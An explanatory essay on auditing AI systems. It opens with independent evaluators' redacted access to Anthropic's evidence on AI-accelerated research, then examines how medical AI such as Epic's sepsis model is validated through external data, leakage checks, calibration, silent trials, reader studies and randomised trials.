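In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so instead of publishing everything, it will let evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The material METR saw included training metrics, computing budgets, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff, according to METR's list as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast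 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

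Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an increase of about 1.9 times, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest figure would mean almost nothing had changed. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot see. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check how likely the acceleration is to continue.

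Even so, METR's access let it learn something the public could not. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

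The redactions apply even to people with a strong claim to see the evidence. A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about them in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Confidential filing would have been an obvious compromise, but the arrangement was voluntary, so the committee could not rely on any duty to file.

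Secrecy on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. A report without redactions can, however, be based on much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had no redactions to declare in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

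*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that relying on evaluators' private judgment is especially risky when there are no settled methods. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so other researchers need the evidence to criticise and improve the methods. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

The sepsis alert is an easier case, because sensitivity has an agreed definition and the counts behind it reveal little to competitors. An auditor could publish how many patients had sepsis, how many of them the software flagged and which version was tested, along with a list of everything the company refused to provide. The weights and patient records could stay confidential, and a hospital could still recalculate the sensitivity.

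## Testing on new data and across patient groups

With a fixed claim and access to the software, the auditor can run the sepsis alert on patients its developers have never seen. This is external validation, a test on data from places, times or patients that played no part in development. The auditor has to:

1. obtain records from hospitals or dates that the company did not use;
2. check that nothing about the test patients leaked into the model;
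3. establish which patients had sepsis, and when it began;
4. run the frozen version, the one the company will sell;
5. compute the results with confidence intervals;
6. break the results down by hospital and by patient group.

### Data the developer has not seen

The safest source of test data is a hospital that has no ties to the company and sends its records straight to the auditor. If a hospital also supplied training data, the auditor can limit the test to patients admitted after the company froze the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 later visits, from March to August 2024. The same Boston-based hospital group supplied both sets, so the result is good evidence of how the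 model performs there but weaker evidence of how it performs elsewhere.

Leakage means that the model has information about the test cases that it would not have in real use. The simplest kind is overlap between the training and test data. Someone with kidney disease may go into hospital four times in a year, and if the company divides its records at random by stay, the model may be trained on three of those stays and tested on the fourth. An auditor can find this overlap by comparing coded patient numbers in the two sets. Language models have the same problem when test questions appear in their training text.

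Leakage through the inputs is harder to spot. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify people with diabetes and got an area under the curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But one of the inputs was HbA1c, a blood test doctors use to diagnose diabetes, and *RISED* acknowledges that a model in real use might not have the result before the diagnosis.

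Diagnostic software can also learn to rely on signs that a patient has already been treated. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The software's area under the curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. It had partly learned to recognise drains, so it was worse at finding the patients who still needed treatment.

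For the sepsis alert, the auditor should check when each input enters the patient's record and look for inputs that exist only because a doctor already suspects an infection, such as an order for antibiotics. The auditor can then repeat the test using only scores from before the first such order. If the sensitivity drops sharply, the alert is mostly flagging patients whose doctors already suspect an infection.

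### Who had sepsis, and when

No single test settles whether a patient had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three definitions that a computer can apply to hospital records:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 |

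As with the grading of eye photographs for IDx-DR, the choice of definition alone changes the result, here by up to nine points.

Automated definitions also depend on what doctors did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, that patient counted as not having it, and a correct alert counted as a false alarm.

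This is why the claim for the imagined alert relies on three doctors who read the records. If each doctor spends 20 minutes on each record, the 4,040 records needed for a reasonable chance of passing would take them 4,040 hours in total. They could save time by reading every record that either the alert or an automated definition flags, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases both missed.

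### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's electronic records software. In 2018 Epic released a sepsis model as part of that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 to 20 minutes.

The FDA never cleared that version. In May 2026 Bayesian Health (2026) announced that its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get 510(k) clearance, which implies that Epic's current version has none either. The FDA treats urgent sepsis alerts as devices, but Epic could argue that it supplies only a score and that each hospital decides whether to attach an alarm, so the model's legal status is open to dispute.

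In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and sent alerts for 18% of all stays, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note.

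These figures imply that among 1,000 patients, about 65 had sepsis and the model flagged 180, of whom only 22 had it. The imagined alert would flag 156 patients, of whom 63 would have sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. It had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

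Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but objected that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

A second Michigan study showed how much depended on timing. It covered 77,000 adults, and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) gives these results:

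| Scores included | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The hospital and the model were the same in every row. An auditor who obtained new data but counted scores from the whole stay would have found a result even better than Epic's own. The auditor would have found the problem by establishing when sepsis began and leaving out scores from after doctors had acted. An auditor with the design documents could have raised it before any testing, because the model used antibiotics as an input.

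Other hospitals' results for the first version of the sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

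### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of cases:

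| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Their figure fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out scores from after the first lactate order, which is often a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. The two teams did the calculation differently, and an auditor would need to find out whether that explains the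 gap.

False alarms remain a problem, since staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case that began within the next 12 hours. The results may also overstate the model's performance, because it was already sending alerts at all four sites. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided this bias by hiding the scores from staff.

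Dutta and colleagues' version caught 82% of cases at a threshold that left 81% of other patients unflagged. A small company that claims 90% on both measures is claiming to do much better than one of the most widely used sepsis models. The claim may be right, but the auditor should check more carefully for leakage.

### Why results change between hospitals

The model's performance depends heavily on the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that it is better at finding sepsis that starts before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that starts during a long, complicated stay. The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, whose specialist centres have more of these complicated cases.

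A broad test population can also make the task look easier than it is. In Dutta and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and it is easy to tell someone with a sprained ankle from someone with sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The company behind the imagined alert sells to general wards, so only the results for admitted patients would be relevant to its claim.

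Hospitals also differ in their working habits. Epic advises them to ignore scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that period, so the researchers excluded them. At Emory, the figure was 10%. The software gives no usable warning for these patients, and an auditor should count them as missed when reporting how well the software will work in a hospital.

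Medical data vary with the equipment used to collect them. Liu and colleagues compared brain scans from four sites and found that, before any standardisation, the largest differences were between sites. If one site supplies most of the sick patients in the training data, a model can appear to detect disease by recognising that site's scans.

Retraining on local patients can help. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose area under the curve fell to 0.60 in a test on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, then rose to 0.75 after local retraining. But retraining gives each hospital a different model, which complicates the audit. The auditor would have to test the retraining procedure at several hospitals and require every later customer to check its own model before using it. Hospitals also can't assume that another hospital's threshold will work as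 well for them. Emory needed a score of 37 to catch 60% of cases, and the same threshold would have caught fewer at Michigan.

### Calibration

A model can rank patients well and still give the wrong risks. Suppose the sepsis alert is well calibrated at the hospital where the company developed it, so that its estimates match what happens. The company then sells it to a hospital with half as much sepsis:

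| Estimated risk | Patients | Cases if the estimates are right | Cases at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 8 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| 48% | 50 | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | 35 |

The area under the curve falls only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.81, but every risk estimate is now twice as high as it should be. Nurses who check everyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more will see 200 patients and find 27 cases instead of 54.

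A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between estimated and actual risk, weighted by the number of patients. Here it is 3.5 percentage points, the same as for software that gave every patient a risk of zero. Dutta and colleagues found a gap of about 5 points at hospitals where 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and they warn that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk. For a rare condition, the auditor should therefore publish the whole table. If the estimates are wrong by a constant factor, as they are here, the company can correct them without retraining the model.

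### Small groups of patients

Suppose that 14 of the 139 sepsis cases in the test are people with kidney disease, and that the alert catches about 90% of them. The margin of error for this group is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14), or about 16 points either way, compared with 5 points for all 139. The formula is only rough for so few cases, since it puts the upper end above 100%. But the interval is still wide with an exact method. If the alert catches 13 of the 14, the exact 95% interval runs from 66% to almost 100%.

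A serious weakness could easily go unnoticed. If the alert really caught only 75% of cases in people with kidney disease, it would still have a 28% chance of catching at least 12 of the 14. Testing many groups can also suggest differences that don't exist. If the alert works equally well for 20 groups and the auditor tests each independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using such tests to find groups that may be at risk, and confirming the result in a larger sample.

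Dutta and colleagues' results include an extreme example. Of 1,397 maternity patients, one had sepsis under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and the area under the curve was 0.04 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05). Under Sepsis-3 there was also one case, and the area under the curve was 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81). Each result depends on a single patient with sepsis, although the narrow intervals make it look precise.

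One way an auditor can deal with a small group is to oversample it. For kidney disease, this means collecting extra patient records until the group has 139 sepsis cases. If 7% of these patients develop sepsis, the auditor needs about 1,990 of them, whereas a random sample of all ward patients would have to include nearly 20,000 people. The auditor then has to give the extra patients less weight in the overall result.

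Another way to get enough cases is to pool hospitals, since ten hospitals with 14 cases each would supply 140. The hospitals don't have to move patient records to do this. In the study by Wong and colleagues, four health systems ran the same analysis separately and combined only the results. But a pooled figure can hide one hospital where the software fails, so the auditor should also publish each hospital's result.

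If neither is practical, the company can restrict its claim. According to the FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, Bayesian Health has not validated its product for children, maternity patients, unstabilised trauma patients or people in the first 90 minutes after surgery. This is honest, but the hospital then needs another way to watch those patients. Excluding patients with kidney disease would work badly because the disease is common on general wards. Liu and colleagues also warn that such limits can create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care.

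Comparing groups is also of little use if the reference standard is unfair. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a widely used American risk score helped choose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost rather than how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had poorer access to care, so the score underestimated their needs and made them less likely to be chosen. A standard fairness check would not have exposed the problem, because the score was well calibrated within each group.

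### Two published procedures

Liu and colleagues' medical algorithmic audit is a joint procedure for developers and hospitals. They first agree what the system is for and which errors would be unacceptable. They then map how patients and data move through the clinic and rank the risks, mainly by how severe and likely each one is. After collecting documents, data and earlier results, they test the system and decide whether to change it, limit its use or withdraw it. The developer can retrain the model, and the hospital knows its own wards and can add human checks.

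The testing begins with a person reading through the system's errors. In the paper's main example, software that detects hip fractures on X-rays had an overall error rate of 2.5%. The auditor noticed that many of the errors involved abnormal bones, such as those of people with Paget's disease, then labelled every such case in the data and found that the error rate for those cases was 50%. A standard breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity would probably have missed this.

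The auditors also try to make the system fail. Liu and colleagues describe a COVID-19 model that could give wrong results because of the position of a patient's shoulders or the left-right marker on an X-ray. To test the sepsis alert, auditors could enter temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, delete a blood result, or delay one by two hours.

RISED, which Bellibatlu and colleagues published in May 2026, is free software that tests a model in under a minute on most datasets. It checks whether small changes to the inputs alter more than 5% of decisions, whether the area under the curve differs by more than 0.05 between the best and worst groups, and whether moving the alert threshold reclassifies more than 10% of patients. The paper calls this last test "sensitivity", which here does not mean the share of cases caught. A model passes a test if the whole confidence interval is within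 the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". RISED also checks speed and whether scores match patients' needs, though a model cannot fail the check on needs.

The researchers trained their own models on six real datasets and one artificial one. The results for the real data were:

| Data | People in the test | Changed inputs | Group differences | Moved threshold |
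|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 1989 | 61 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Fail |
| Hospital stays with diabetes, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Diabetes survey, 2023 | 5,423 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Heart disease survey, 2024 | 1,950 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Diabetes survey with blood tests, 2021–2023 | 820 | Pass | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Heart disease telephone survey, 2024 | 8,978 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

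None of these models is on sale, so the table does not show how many commercial products would fail. Some of the failures on group differences are convincing. In the 2024 heart disease survey, the gap was 0.33 and was still 0.22 after the researchers left out groups with fewer than 30 people.

The threshold failures mean less because the test moves the threshold from 50% to as low as 10% and as high as 90%, a far bigger change than most hospitals would make. The test also fails models that correctly give many patients a risk of 20% or 30%, and it passes any model that gives every patient either 0% or 100%, however often it is wrong. All six models passed a more realistic check, which counts patients whose predicted risk is within 5 percentage points of the threshold.

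RISED takes few resources to run and is repeatable, and its results are hard to dispute afterwards because its pass marks can be set in advance. But it does not check the test data or the diagnoses. Bellibatlu and colleagues present Epic's model as the standard example of a failure that testing before use did not reveal, yet none of their tests checks when an input was entered in the record. Leakage can even improve the verdict. For example, the diabetes model that used HbA1c as an input got the mildest results in the table.

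The medical algorithmic audit would have had a better chance of catching Epic's problem, since mapping the clinic means asking what doctors have already done when the alert appears. But someone still has to think to ask, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people with both clinical and technical training are rare. For the sepsis alert, the auditor could follow their stages and, within them, use RISED's checks on inputs and groups. The rules should also require a separate result for scores produced before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, so that finding this kind of leakage does not depend on the auditor's skill.

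## Testing the system in the hands of its users

Suppose the sepsis alert passes its tests on new data and, among 1,000 ward patients, flags 63 of the 70 who develop sepsis. In 36 of those cases, the alert arrives before staff have ordered treatment. Nurses respond to 24 of these alerts, and in 18 cases a doctor starts treatment earlier than they otherwise would have. The alert's sensitivity is 90%, but it has changed the care of only 26% of the patients with sepsis. An auditor can use records to count the patients flagged and the alerts that arrived before treatment was ordered. The other two counts depend on how nurses and doctors respond, so someone has to test the software with them.

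### Ignored, over-trusted or impossible to act on

Nurses may ignore the alerts because three in five are false. They may also be unable to act on one, for example if the only doctor covering six wards at night is busy on another ward.

Over-trust is harder to notice, because the staff appear to be using the software as intended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably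 lose its users' trust, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday practice. But they show that having an expert check the output is a weaker safeguard than regulators may assume.

The same group of users can ignore a system's advice in some cases and trust it too much in others. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 patient records from Kenyan clinics where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, though many of those notes may have needed no change. Reviewers judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of these the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes.

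How software presents its advice can affect how much people rely on it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw a traffic-light rating of each answer's likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although it is unrealistic for half the cases to contain errors. An auditor should therefore test the screen that customers will get, and treat a redesigned screen as a change to the product.

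### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, the software runs on data from current patients while the hospital hides its output from the staff treating them, so a wrong prediction can't hurt anyone. The data have the same delays and gaps that they will have after the sale.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is caused by an obstruction. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages and the side of the affected kidney differed from those in the original data, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

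For the sepsis alert, a shadow deployment would show how many messages each nurse would get per shift, how often blood results reach the software too late, and how many alerts would come before staff had acted. Because staff never see the alerts, the alerts can't influence which patients count as sepsis cases. The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden alert flags a patient whom staff seem to have missed. The deployment is no longer silent if someone steps in each time, but if nobody does, the hospital may have to explain why it ignored a warning.

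There is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, so a company can run its system for two quiet weeks on one ward and call that a silent trial. A regulator could easily fix this by specifying a minimum number of cases and the results to report. But even a long silent trial would not show how nurses would respond to the system's output.

### Reader studies

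A reader study gives clinicians a fixed set of cases and compares their decisions with and without the AI. It takes days instead of months, and researchers can include rare cases and deliberate mistakes.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use either their ordinary reference sources alone or those sources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 physicians. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians used it.

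For the sepsis alert, nurses could work through simulated shifts with the same share of false alerts as on the real ward. Some of the simulated patients should deteriorate without triggering an alert, to test whether nurses assume that a patient without an alert is well. But nurses who know that researchers are watching, and who have no other patients to look after, will probably respond more carefully than they would on a real night shift.

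### When the public uses the model

A study of people with no medical training found the largest gap between a model's performance and its users'. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

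When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Each of the four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time.

In the transcripts, information got lost at two points. First, the models failed to mention a relevant condition in about 31% of conversations, often because people left out important symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. Second, participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Small differences in wording also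 mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real users would not have revealed this. In several cases a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

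An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, since people with experience of language models had probably written those queries. The criticism is fair because a complete written scenario is much easier to work with than a worried person's first message, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, which is the one that matters to a regulator. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants used them in autumn 2024, and current models are far more capable. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but only a new test with real users would show whether that helps. The participants were also not ill or frightened, which could have made them more or less careful.

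### Before-and-after studies

A hospital can compare its results from the year before it installed the alert with those from the year after. This is cheap and uses real patients and staff, but other changes over the same period, such as a change in staffing, a mild flu season or a new antibiotic policy, can look like effects of the software.

The alert can also change who counts as a patient with sepsis. Suppose 14 of 70 patients with sepsis died in the year before the alert was introduced, a death rate of 20%. The next year, the alert leads doctors to diagnose another 20 mild cases that would have cleared up unnoticed. If 14 patients die again, the death rate falls to 14 out of 90, or 16%. The company could advertise a fall of more than a fifth even though the alert saved nobody. Counting deaths among all ward patients would avoid this error, but a mild flu season could still lower the count.

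### Randomised trials and the MASAI result

Random assignment deals with these problems because the season and the staffing affect both groups alike. The largest of the trials described here is MASAI, which ran within Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

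The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Many of them are cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women, whom the trial enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022:

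| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The upper end of the interval was below 1.20, so the AI met that standard. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

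The interval cancer rate is a better measure of benefit than sensitivity, because finding harmless cancers improves only sensitivity. The figures imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, which agrees with the 29% increase in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some of the extra 80 may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Even if all of them were, and the AI prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

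The strongest practical argument for the AI is that it achieved these results while reducing radiologists' reading work by 44%. A health service short of radiologists has a good enough reason to buy a system that saves this much work if its results are no worse.

### Randomising wards instead of patients

MASAI could assign each woman separately because reading one mammogram has little effect on how a radiologist reads the next. A sepsis alert for one patient, however, can affect the care of others. If nurses get alerts for half the patients on a ward, they may learn to spot the same signs in the other half, or may be so busy answering alerts that they neglect those patients. Either effect would distort the comparison.

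*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used a design that can measure such spillovers. The researchers randomly divided 179 physicians into two groups, then gave a chatbot to a random half of one group's patients. Comparing the patients in that group who didn't get the chatbot with the other group's patients shows whether the physicians changed how they treated everyone.

The simpler solution is to assign whole wards, but this makes the trial larger. Patients on the same ward share nurses, doctors and habits, so their results tend to be alike, and a second patient from a ward adds less information than a patient from a new one. The intra-ward correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. With m patients per ward, the sample has to grow by this factor:

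1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the trial needs about twice as many patients. Keeping each ward in the trial for longer has diminishing returns. At this correlation, a ward with 50 patients is equivalent to about 25 independent patients, one with 500 is equivalent to about 46, and no ward can be equivalent to more than 50.

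A trial of whether the alert prevents one in ten sepsis deaths would need roughly 200,000 patients if each could be assigned individually. If whole wards were assigned instead, it would need 396,000 patients across 7,920 wards, which is too large a trial for any small company to run.

A trial of whether the alert leads to earlier treatment is much more realistic. Suppose that half of patients with sepsis now get antibiotics within three hours of onset, and the company expects the alert to raise this to 60%. Without clustering, the trial would need 384 patients with sepsis in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each ward supplies 50 of these patients and the correlation within wards is 0.02, the trial needs 16 wards per group. At 7% prevalence, each ward would have to follow about 714 patients, or roughly 22,900 across both groups. Treatment times depend heavily on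 a ward's habits, so the correlation could be higher. At 0.05, the trial would need 27 wards per group.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial that randomized clinicians instead of wards. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to use the electronic record with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The model checked their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Neither the patients nor the staff who telephoned them afterwards knew which officers had used the model.

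Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is clear evidence of an effect. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. A future trial could avoid much of this imbalance by balancing the two groups within each clinic.

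Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the documented diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate if the clinician had the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier, non-randomised study of 39,849 visits to the same network, also found better care in the clinicians' records but no significant difference in what patients reported.

This may be partly because clinicians did not make full use of good advice. Reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4%.

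The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for any advice tool. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Under its assumptions about clustering, the trial would have needed about 32,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting five fewer failures per 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

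### Reporting guidelines

Three guidelines set out what researchers should report about such studies. DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies in live use, and covers usability, over-reliance, how often users override the system, and unintended effects on their work. SPIRIT-AI is for the plan of a randomised trial, and CONSORT-AI is for the published results. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, researchers following either of these two should specify the AI system, its inputs, how people work with it, and how errors and updates are handled.

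An auditor can use the guidelines to spot gaps in a company's evidence. But the guidelines set no pass mark, so a company can follow all three and still report that its product doesn't work.

### Should a trial be compulsory before sale?

The main argument for compulsory trials is that surrogate measures, used in place of benefit to patients, can mislead. The clearest evidence comes from Bean and colleagues, who found that the models were right 95% of the time but people using them did worse than people without them. The Kenyan trial is weaker evidence, because better notes may have helped patients too little for the trial to detect. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that a new drug needs clinical trial evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, usually from large randomised trials, while very few cleared AI devices have been tested in any trial of patient outcomes.

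One objection to requiring trials is that the product changes before the trial ends. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared over a year later. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such models can do. A rule that required a new trial for every version would leave patients with outdated software.

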